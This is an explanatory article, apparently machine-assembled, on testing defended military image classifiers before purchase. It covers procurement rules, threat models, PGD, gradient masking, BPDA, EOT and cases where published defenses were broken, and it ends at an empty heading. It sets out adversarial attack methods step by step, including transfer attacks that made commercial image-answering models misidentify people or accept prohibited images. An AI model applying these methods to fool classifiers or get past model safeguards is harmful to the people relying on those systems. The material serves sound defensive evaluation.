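# Adaptive attacks and gradient masking in acceptance tests of defended military AI models

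## What is an acceptance test of a defended model?

A buyer uses an acceptance test to decide whether to take delivery of a system. A defended model is a machine-learning model together with every component that its maker has added to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed to make the model give a wrong output. Researchers had fooled spam filters this way by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how to do it to neural networks. Defenses followed, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a history of published defenses that their developers tested against fairly weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. Before an army pays for a defended model, it has to judge whether stronger attacks would break that model's defenses too.

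Suppose an army wants an image classifier for drone footage. The software cuts each vehicle out of a video frame and gives it one label: tank, armored carrier, truck, bus or car. The vendor includes a defense, a filter that cleans up each picture before it reaches the classifier, and promises that the filter removes whatever an enemy might have added. The defended model is the filter and the classifier together. The army has to test them as one unit, because an attack that works on the bare classifier may fail when the filter is in place, and the final label is what matters in the field.

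### What acceptance decides, and who tests

In the United States, *Part 46* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, defines acceptance as the act by which an authorized government representative takes ownership of goods or approves a service. Under *46.501 General*, the government also acknowledges by accepting goods that they meet the contract's quality and quantity requirements.

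After acceptance, the buyer has little recourse. The standard clause makes acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud or whatever else the contract provides, and the government must prove that an exception applies. Bradley's *Absent Timely Revocation Government Acceptance Is Conclusive* (2020), a law firm's note, describes a dispute over thermal sights for armored vehicles. The government contended that some of the sights were defective, but the board that heard the case rejected the claim because the government had accepted them, had not revoked its acceptance in time and had declined to put a warranty in the contract.

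Suppose that six months after delivery an enemy finds a way to make the drone classifier label tanks as buses. The army would have to argue that the weakness was latent, and the vendor would answer that a competent test would have exposed it. The contract's wording matters just as much. If it requires only 90 percent accuracy on ordinary test images, a model that any skilled attacker can fool can still conform, and the army would have no clear ground for refusing delivery.

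American programs test in stages. On cto.mil, the Pentagon's developmental-test office describes contractor verification, developmental testing and operational testing as a continuum. Developmental testing compares a system with its specifications. According to *Development Test and Evaluation*, a page on AcqNotes, a reference site for defense buyers, the program manager learns from it whether the system complies with the contract. Operational testing is a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. For the drone classifier, developmental testers would run labeled images through the model in a laboratory, attack it there and compare the scores with the contract. Operational testers would fly the drone over real vehicles, some under camouflage, while a crew read the model's labels.

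Attacks built for one particular defense fit developmental testing better than operational testing because they need access to the model, computing time and many failed attempts. According to AcqNotes' summary of the practice, operational tests should use only validated and accredited representations of a threat unless the testers coordinate otherwise with the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. A newly invented attack has no accreditation. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, also puts a well-resourced red team (a group that plays the enemy) at the developmental stage, though mainly out of concern about hidden flaws in open-source components.

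The vendor tests first. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a contractor must offer only goods that meet the contract's requirements, keep evidence of this when the contract calls for it, and run every test in the contract except those the government reserves for itself. The program manager, who is in charge of the purchase, plans the remaining tests. The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* lists what the test plan must contain, including objectives, funding, and entrance and exit criteria for each phase. Government testers then make their own assessment. Each service has an independent test agency, according to AcqNotes' *Department of Defense Test Organizations*, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews operational results on major programs for the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

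For commercial products, by contrast, the government by default relies on the vendor's existing quality system instead of doing its own testing before the vendor offers the goods, unless market custom includes inspection during production. A program manager who wants outsiders to attack a commercial classifier at that stage cannot count on the default rules to require it.

### The threat model

A test is meaningful only if it sets limits on the attacker, because an enemy who can rewrite the model's weights will always win. The threat model states those limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

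An attack may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific wrong label (a targeted attack). An army may care little if the classifier confuses trucks with cars but a great deal if it confuses tanks with buses.

A test usually defines the attacker's capabilities as a limit on how far the attacker may change the input. A common limit in research lets each pixel's brightness change by at most 8 levels out of 256, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real enemies paint hulls and hang nets rather than edit pixels. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel limit matches real threats poorly, but they think it almost certain that a model that fails under it will also fail under more realistic conditions. A pixel test is therefore more useful for rejecting a defense than for accepting one.

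An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model and its defense, including the weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST calls anything in between gray-box access, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters.

A stated threat model also makes a vendor's claim testable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) offers an example of a complete claim: 90 percent accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. A single experiment could refute this claim, but none could refute the promise that a filter removes "whatever an enemy might have added," because it includes neither a limit nor a score. The limits also apply to the testers. An attack that needs a change of 0.1 does not refute a claim of robustness up to 0.031,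 though it may show that the product has little use.

### Why testers should know the design

Carlini and colleagues want the attacker in a test to know how the defense works, a rule they take from cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from an 1883 essay, is that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. New random numbers that the defense draws for each image can meet both conditions, but the drone classifier's filter meets neither. The enemy may recover the filter from a crashed drone, and the army cannot field a new design every time that happens.

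A National Academies study finds that published attacks tend to require unimpeded access to the model, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary cyber protections. The same chapter weakens this finding by noting that attacks transfer, so an enemy can build an adversarial example on a model he has and use it against one he doesn't. The finding is a fair reason to rank white-box attack below other risks in the field, but a weak reason to keep the weights from testers, who have limited time to stand in for an enemy who may have years. The usual justification for white-box attacks, which NIST gives, is that they make strong assumptions in order to show how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. Robustness to white-box attack also implies robustness to black-box attack under the same limits, but the reverse does not hold.

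### How a standard attack works

Most attacks on image classifiers solve an optimization problem. Write x for the image, y for its true label and δ for the change that the attacker adds. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label. The attacker's problem is then:

maximize L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker looks for the change that makes the model most wrong, among all changes no larger than ε. The bars denote the size of the change, measured here as the largest change to any single pixel. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas the attacker leaves the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it.

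The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It improves the picture in small steps, and one step looks like this:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

The symbol ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one number for each pixel, which shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction. The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount α in its direction, and Proj then brings any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. Four steps upward bring it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The attacker repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times,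 often from several random starting points. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label with the desired one and lowers the loss instead.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on classifiers of handwritten digits and small color photographs. The loss rose quickly and leveled off, and when they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several sample images, the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. This is a good reason to begin with PGD, but it provides little assurance about a model whose gradient doesn't help an attack find adversarial inputs.

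### What the scores mean

Suppose the army tests the drone classifier on 1,000 vehicle images. It labels 940 correctly with no attack, 700 under PGD, and 720 under an attack that uses no gradients. The two attacks succeed on partly different images, so the classifier labels only 610 correctly under both. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under the strongest attack tried. Athalye and colleagues recommend choosing the strongest attack for each image separately, since an enemy would use whichever one worked. Robust accuracy is then 61 percent, and reporting the PGD result alone would overstate it as 70 percent.

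The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Here the attacks made the model mislabel 330 of the 940 images it had labeled correctly, a rate of 35 percent. A tester who also counts the 60 images the model had wrong before the attacks would report 390 of 1,000, or 39 percent. Usage differs, so a contract that sets a threshold has to specify which count applies.

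The 61 percent is an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack, because further attacks may lower it but cannot raise it. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to show only one way past a defense, while the defender has to show that no way exists. If the vendor claimed 80 percent and one attack method within the threat model leaves 61, the claim is false. A single fooled image would not refute it, because the claim is about average accuracy. If the attack had left 85 percent, the army would have learned only that this attack, with these settings and run by these testers, had failed.

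Even a test with many more images can miss failures that an adversary could find. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of catching the failure, but an adversary who searches for it may find it. Mathematical proof is a partial solution. For some models, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter an image's label. Such a proof covers only the images it was worked out for, and most provable methods need a network designed for the purpose.

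### Fixed and adaptive attacks

How much evidence a failed attack gives that a defense works depends on how the tester chose the attack. A fixed attack is chosen without regard to the defense under test, such as PGD with its default settings or a stored set of images that already fooled another model. Fixed attacks are easy to run and repeat, and they let a buyer compare vendors on equal terms. The buyer can return a defense that fails one to the vendor without further testing.

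In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defense after its design is final, then builds or modifies an attack to defeat it, restricted only by the threat model. For the drone classifier, a tester would read the filter's code, work out what kinds of change pass through it, and search among those for one that makes the classifier label a tank as a bus.

Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use. They reason that researchers tuned existing attacks and their default settings on existing defenses, so an attack may well fail on a new defense because it is poorly suited to that defense, even if the model is weak. The National Academies also find that designers build defenses to stop known attacks and that these defenses fail against novel ones.

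A vendor's report that it tried its own adaptive attack is also not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the defenses' designers had tried some adaptive attack and reported good results. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen with known techniques, and in most cases reduced the defended model's accuracy to that of an undefended one. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Some defenses also produce gradient masking, in which the model gives an attacker no useful gradient although adversarial examples still exist. The model can then score well against PGD while being as weak as before.

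## Why do defenses pass fixed attacks and then fail?

One common reason is gradient masking, which is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### How a filter can hide the gradient

A hypothetical classifier takes images of two pixels, with brightnesses a and b between 0 and 1. It computes the score s = 2a − b − 0.28 and outputs "vehicle" when s is above 0. For the image (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.22, so the classifier correctly outputs "vehicle." The attacker may change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.1.

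PGD succeeds against the undefended classifier. The gradient of s is (2, −1), so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second both lower the score. At (0.4, 0.6) the score is −0.08, and the classifier no longer detects a vehicle.

Now the vendor adds a filter that rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before it reaches the classifier, hoping to remove small changes. If the attacker darkens the first pixel from 0.50 to 0.49, the filter rounds it back to 0.5 and the score stays at 0.22. The gradient measures how the score responds to such tiny changes, so it is now zero for both pixels. PGD has no direction to follow and stays at (0.5, 0.5).

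But (0.4, 0.6) still fools the model, because rounding doesn't change those values. The filter also makes the model slightly weaker. The attacker's allowed changes form a square around the original image, and the inputs that fool the bare classifier fill 1/25 of that square. With the filter, they fill 1/16, because it rounds any first pixel below 0.45 to 0.4 and any second pixel above 0.55 to 0.6.

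A tester who starts PGD at a random point in the square has a 1 in 16 chance of landing on an input that fools the model, so a few dozen restarts would probably expose the weakness. Real images have thousands of pixels. If ten of them each had to land in the right quarter of their range, the chance would be about one in a million, and with thousands it would be practically zero.

### From gradient masking to obfuscated gradients

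Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues named gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). One of their examples is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the image rarely changes which training image is most similar, so the attacker gets no gradient. Researchers had nevertheless fooled such classifiers by altering images to fool a smoothed version, then using the same images against the original.

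Papernot and colleagues turned this trick into a general attack. They started with 100 images of handwritten digits, had the target model label them, and trained a substitute model on those labels. They then altered the images in directions the substitute was sensitive to, had the target label the new images, and trained the substitute again. Because they had built the substitute, they could compute its gradient and use it to make adversarial examples for the target. After 800 queries, these examples fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96 percent of the time and one hosted by Google 89 percent of the time, although the permitted change was large, at 0.3 per pixel.

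The same attack also worked against defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a model's response around its training images. The defense held when the team computed a one-step gradient attack directly on a distilled model, but it failed at every setting they tried when they computed the attack on an undistilled substitute. Distillation had hidden the directions in which the model was weak, and the team could find them using the substitute.

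A model can learn to mask its gradient during training, as happens with distillation. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that the defense's design necessarily causes. They describe three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The rounding filter produces them, and so can numerical errors in a defense that looks smooth on paper.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use random numbers, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws.

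Exploding and vanishing gradients usually come from defenses that run a network many times in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input. To compute the gradient through the loop, an attacker multiplies one factor per pass. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than a millionth of a billionth, which is too small to guide the attack, and fifty factors of 2 give a number too large to guide it.

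### Recovering the gradient

Athalye and colleagues' answer to shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Call the classifier f and the filter g, so that the defended model is f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is the product of two parts:

∇f(g(x)) = g′(x) · ∇f, with ∇f computed at the filtered image g(x)

The filter's rate of change, g′(x), is zero for rounding, so the whole product is zero. The second part is the ordinary gradient of the classifier and doesn't cause the problem.

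A filter that cleans up images must return something close to what it received, or it would ruin the classifier's accuracy. In symbols, g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns its input exactly has a rate of change of 1, so the attacker puts 1 in place of g′(x):

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at g(x)

The attacker runs the image through the real filter, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and applies the resulting step to the unfiltered image. In the two-pixel example, that gradient is (2, −1) everywhere. With steps of 0.02, the image moves from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.48, 0.52), then (0.46, 0.54), then (0.44, 0.56). The first two steps leave the score at 0.22 because the filter rounds both images back to (0.5, 0.5), but BPDA continues. After the third step, the filter returns (0.4, 0.6), the score drops to −0.08 and the label flips. Two more steps bring the unfiltered image to (0.4,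 0.6), the limit of what the attacker may change.

The general form of BPDA works on any component that blocks the gradient, even one deep inside a network or one whose output doesn't resemble its input. The attacker finds a smooth function that behaves similarly, then uses the real component in the forward pass to get the model's output and the smooth function in the backward pass to get the gradient. Athalye and colleagues did this to thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold and is flat everywhere else, so they replaced the jump with a ramp that begins to rise at the threshold. The ramp's gradient is approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

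The attacker uses the substitute only on the backward pass because the forward pass has to compute the defended model's actual output. Suppose the attacker left the rounding filter out of both passes. The search might stop at (0.40, 0.54), where the bare classifier's score is −0.02. The real filter would round this image to (0.4, 0.5), which scores 0.02, and the model would again classify it as "vehicle". When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defense that uses a generative model to clean images.

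An attacker can also avoid a defense's long optimization loop through reparameterization. The attacker writes the image x as h(z) and searches over z instead of x. The function h must be smooth and produce only images that the defense g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The defended model's output is then f(h(z)), and the attacker can compute its gradient without going through the loop.

Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit. For every incoming image, the defense searches for the z whose picture is closest and classifies that picture instead. An attacker can use the same generator to look for a z whose picture resembles the original digit but gets the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues found such pictures every time. A perfect search would have returned those pictures unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search was imperfect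 and often settled on a different picture, which blocked the attack by accident. Athalye and colleagues had to switch to BPDA, which worked less than half the time. A tester therefore needs the software that the vendor will deliver, because an attack designed from its description alone may fail.

### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defenses whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and they attacked each one under the threat model its designers had set. Seven of the nine had obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

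| Defense | How it works | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack, per designers | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces brightness with ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean pieces | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from similar ones | Shattered | No accuracy figure; adaptive attack had 0% success | 5% |
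| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | No figure | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% |
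| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | None found | Claim upheld | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples from an earlier model | None found | 16% | 15% |

The rows do not rank the defenses, because the designers used different images and different limits on the attacker. Defense-GAN was tested only on handwritten digits, which are much easier to defend than photographs. Local intrinsic dimensionality was originally presented as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense.

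In several cases the designers had considered the possibility of a stronger attack and dismissed it. PixelDefend's designers thought an attack through the whole system was impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required, but BPDA avoided both problems. The designers of random resizing called an attack on a larger set of random patterns computationally impossible, yet EOT reduced their model's accuracy to zero.

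These figures are old, and a vendor offering a military classifier today will probably offer something newer, but testers still make the same mistake. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of research on robustness testing, describes recent work on defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Testers had been computing incorrect gradients through these defenses, and nobody could measure the defenses properly until researchers supplied correct ones.

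Privacy research has made the same mistake. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct recognizable training images, such as faces, from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers often tested privacy defenses with a fixed attack at its published settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer changed the attack's loss function and made its initial steps ten times larger. On one set of faces, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognized as the right person rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the defense. For one defense, it rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent. Some of the largest increases came on the defenses with the best reported privacy, as one would expect if the fixed attack had been failing for reasons unrelated to privacy.

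### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.031. It adds no filter, random numbers or loop to the model. The developers run PGD on the training images and then adjust the model's parameters θ so that it labels the altered images correctly:

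minimize over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner part of adversarial training is the same problem an attacker solves in a standard attack. Training therefore lowers the loss at the worst inputs PGD can find, whereas a rounding filter only stops PGD from finding them. The trained model's gradient remains available to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues used it to fool the model on many images, but could not push accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

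That success is modest, since the model still mislabeled more than half of the images under attack. Athalye and colleagues add that training against attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set amount gives only limited protection against attacks with a different kind of limit. They also note that researchers had found the method difficult to use on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

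A vendor's statement that it used adversarial training also doesn't rule out masking, because the result depends on the attack used in training. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on one-step attacks with a limit of 0.15 and then attacked it with a limit of 0.3. Examples computed on the model itself fooled it 10 percent of the time, but examples from a substitute fooled it 39 percent of the time. The model had become robust mainly to very small changes. When they trained with a limit of 0.3, both rates fell to about 1 percent.

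Thermometer encoding is a second example. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy, but they had trained against an attack that worked poorly against the encoding. BPDA cut accuracy to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. More recently, *Auto-ART* cites a finding that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings, making a model look more robust than it is.

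### Does masking at least raise the attacker's cost?

A vendor could concede all this and still argue that masking makes attacks harder. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for that view. The paper's defense is meant for attackers with black-box access, who can change an image slightly, see how the model's probabilities change, and estimate the gradient from the differences. The defense adjusts the probabilities so that the estimate points in a misleading direction, without changing the top label.

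The tests included the Square attack, which needs no gradient. It alters random square regions of the image and keeps the alterations that lower the model's confidence. With at most 1,000 queries per image and a maximum change of 0.05 per pixel, the defense cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99 to 31 percent. On ImageNet, with a different type of network, the rate fell from 98 to 34 percent. The defense added about 15 percent to the computing time per image. It helps substantially against an enemy who can see the model's probabilities but gets only 1,000 queries per image.

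The adaptive tests in the same study are weaker evidence. One used EOT, but the defense isn't random, so averaging ten identical answers only uses up queries. The other changed direction whenever the search stalled, and it succeeded 30 percent of the time, no better than the ordinary Square attack on the same network. Neither test tried the most obvious attack, which uses only the top label. The defense doesn't change that label, so the attacker gets exactly the same answers as from the undefended model. Label-only attacks tend to need more queries, as Javeri and colleagues point out, but the defense doesn't increase that number. The substitute attack on Amazon and Google used only labels and needed 800 queries in total.

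*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports how many queries attacks needed against a malware detector defended partly by rounding. The Square attack succeeded 24 percent of the time and took 2,847 queries on average, while an attack based on labels alone succeeded 19 percent of the time and took 1,923. The paper takes these low success rates as a sign of genuine robustness, and they are at least inconsistent with a defense that stops only gradient attacks. The query counts are weaker evidence that an attack takes much effort, because an enemy who has recovered the software and can run 100 queries a second would need less than half a minute to run 2,847.

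Gradient-free attacks are normally weaker than white-box attacks on a model with a useful gradient, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites this pattern as a sign that its own defense doesn't mask gradients. The failure of a gradient-free attack such as Square is therefore not enough to show that a model is robust.

Transfer attacks can work with almost no queries to the target model. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The companies keep the weights secret, so outsiders cannot compute the models' gradients. The team instead ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and submitted the resulting images to the commercial ones. Across hundreds of attempts to make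 six models misidentify people or accept prohibited images, success rates ranged from 22 to 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound, because a real attacker could try several versions of an image in private and use the one that worked.

How well this carries over to military systems depends on whether the enemy can find or train a similar model. Doing so is easy for ordinary color photographs but may be much harder for images from an unusual sensor.

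In white-box tests, Athalye and colleagues don't consider one model more robust than another if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is right for an enemy with a captured copy, who can spend weeks preparing one camouflage pattern and then paint it on every tank. Extra attack effort is better evidence of robustness when each query exposes the attacker or requires a live encounter. But an enemy under a drone doesn't see the classifier's probabilities, so a defense that distorts them would add no protection.

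## How can testers tell that a good score comes from masked gradients?

Suppose the drone classifier keeps 85 percent accuracy under PGD. A tester can run a few more attacks and compare the scores to find out whether PGD missed adversarial examples. This often works because some combinations of scores cannot occur when every attack is working properly.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five such signs of gradient masking.

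One sign of masked gradients is that one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack can adjust its direction after every step, so it should find at least as many adversarial examples as a one-step attack. If it finds fewer, its search has probably got stuck.

One sign of masked gradients is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including ignoring the gradient, so if using the gradient makes the attack worse, the gradient is misleading.

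One sign of masked gradients is that unbounded attacks succeed less than 100 percent of the time. With no limit on the change, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace a picture of a tank with a picture of a bus. Even a limit of 0.5 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attacker turn every image into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

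Random search can find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation limit. If any of them fools the model on an image where PGD failed, that suggests the model's gradients are masked.

One sign of masked gradients is that the attack's success rate doesn't rise when testers raise the limit on changes to the image. Every change allowed under a limit of 8 brightness levels is also allowed under a limit of 16, so a much larger limit should produce many more successes.

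The rounding filter on the two-pixel classifier shows some of these signs. PGD never leaves its starting point, however large the limit, while random search succeeds once in 16 tries. But a one-step attack does no better than an iterative one, since both fail completely. A sign can therefore be missing even when gradients are masked, so a tester has to check all five.

### The Sabre case

Sabre, a filter that Diallo and Patras presented at a leading security conference in 2024, cleans up an input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. They reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 11 percent.

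Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out several warning signs in one defense's own published results. The results showed about 93 percent accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image gray. PGD with 100 steps was less effective than a one-step attack. On recordings of spoken commands, the model scored 84 percent with no attack and 96 percent under PGD.

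Carlini traced the problem to one line of the evaluation code. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, but the code used BPDA to replace it with a much cruder one. When he removed BPDA, accuracy under attack fell to zero on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, it fell below 5 percent with the original 7 attack steps and to zero with 100.

Diallo and Patras then released three revised versions. The first rounded the pixels with a function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. This time BPDA was suitable, and Carlini's attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image but on only 21 percent of the digits, where the filter turned each pixel fully black or white. The second version scored 90 percent on CIFAR-10. Carlini reduced that to zero by leaving out the rounding step while searching for adversarial examples and restoring it for the final test. Against the third version, PGD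 raised accuracy to 100 percent, so he reversed the direction of its steps and accuracy dropped to 4 percent. Carlini is the only source for that last result. He says Diallo and Patras would not check the images he sent them.

They replied that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. They also accepted the gray-image argument in theory, but said no attack is guaranteed to find such changes. In saying this, they conceded the main point for a buyer, which is that adversarial examples existed and the attack had missed them.

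Expert reviewers accepted the paper despite these signs, so an army should run its own checks even on a published defense. It should also repeat them whenever the vendor changes the defense, since each revision of Sabre masked the gradient in a new way.

### Why passing all five proves little

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to cite the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample, parametric noise injection, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. This defense adds fresh random noise inside the network each time it runs, usually to the weights, and learns the noise's strength during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues relied on a report by the defense's designers that it shows none of the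 five signs, and did not publish a full rerun of the list.

They trained one network with the noise and one without it on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. With changes limited to 4/255 per pixel, ten-step PGD left the plain network with 50.9 percent accuracy and the noisy one with 60.6 percent, so the noise seemed to help by almost 10 points. When they added EOT with 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5 percent, about 6 points below the plain one. In all 16 combinations of network, noise setting and limit that they tried, the noise raised accuracy against ordinary PGD and lowered it against PGD with EOT.

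The list probably missed this because the noise only weakened the attack, while most of the five signs appear when a gradient attack fails badly. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, so extra steps and larger limits still help. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but they don't think that would catch every case either.

### Checking how the attack ran

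Testers check for the five signs by comparing final scores. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead presents software that monitors the attack for six specific faults.

| Fault | How the software detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
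| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Correct the attack's code |
| Early stop | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model | Attack the whole defense |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss function |

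The tester checks for the first two faults on a few images before running the full attack, since either would make the run useless. Discarding successful attacks is a common error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

Researchers tested software that flags failed attacks by rerunning attacks on several published defenses, using 100 images for each. One defense combined several networks, and its designers had attacked it with only ten PGD steps. The software detected that the attack had stopped too early, and with 100 steps accuracy fell from 48 percent to zero. Another defense made the loss extremely jagged. EOT, longer runs and corrected code cut its accuracy from 67 to 9 percent. An adversarially trained model kept 48 percent accuracy and triggered no indicator, so the software doesn't flag every defense.

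Testers can't tell from an alarm how wrong a score is. On six newer defenses, the attack hit dead ends on at least two of the ten images checked, so their scores may be too high, but only a better attack could show by how much. Pintor and colleagues also caution that a run with no alarms doesn't rule out a stronger attack, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

### Planting adversarial examples

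A tester can also check an attack by running it on a model known to be vulnerable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to build such a model from the defense itself.

For the drone classifier, the tester would start with one picture of a tank and make many random variations of it, some well inside the limit on the attacker's changes and others exactly at the limit. The tester removes the network's last layer, which turns the network's internal measurements into a label, and keeps the rest, including the filter. The tester then trains a new last layer to give one label to the original picture and the inner variations, and another label to the variations at the limit. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each variation at the limit is an adversarial example, because it is within the limit but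 gets a different label from the original. If it can't, the tester skips that picture.

The tester now runs the vendor's attack on this modified model and repeats the process for many pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed at least 95 percent of the time. They also try random changes, using about as many queries as the attack did. If random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is strong.

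The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed the test. The attack on a defense by Sarkar and colleagues succeeded on only 4 percent of the modified models. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With those statistics held constant and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack succeeded on every modified model. The revised attack cut the real defense's accuracy from about 60 percent to 1 percent or less.

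Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The modified model never mislabels the original image, so the test couldn't expose this error. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

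Four improved attacks also failed the test even though they had broken the real defenses. An attack that fails the test is therefore too weak to support a claim of robustness, whether or not the model is robust. The test also requires retraining the model's last layer, which a tester who can only send in images can't do.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

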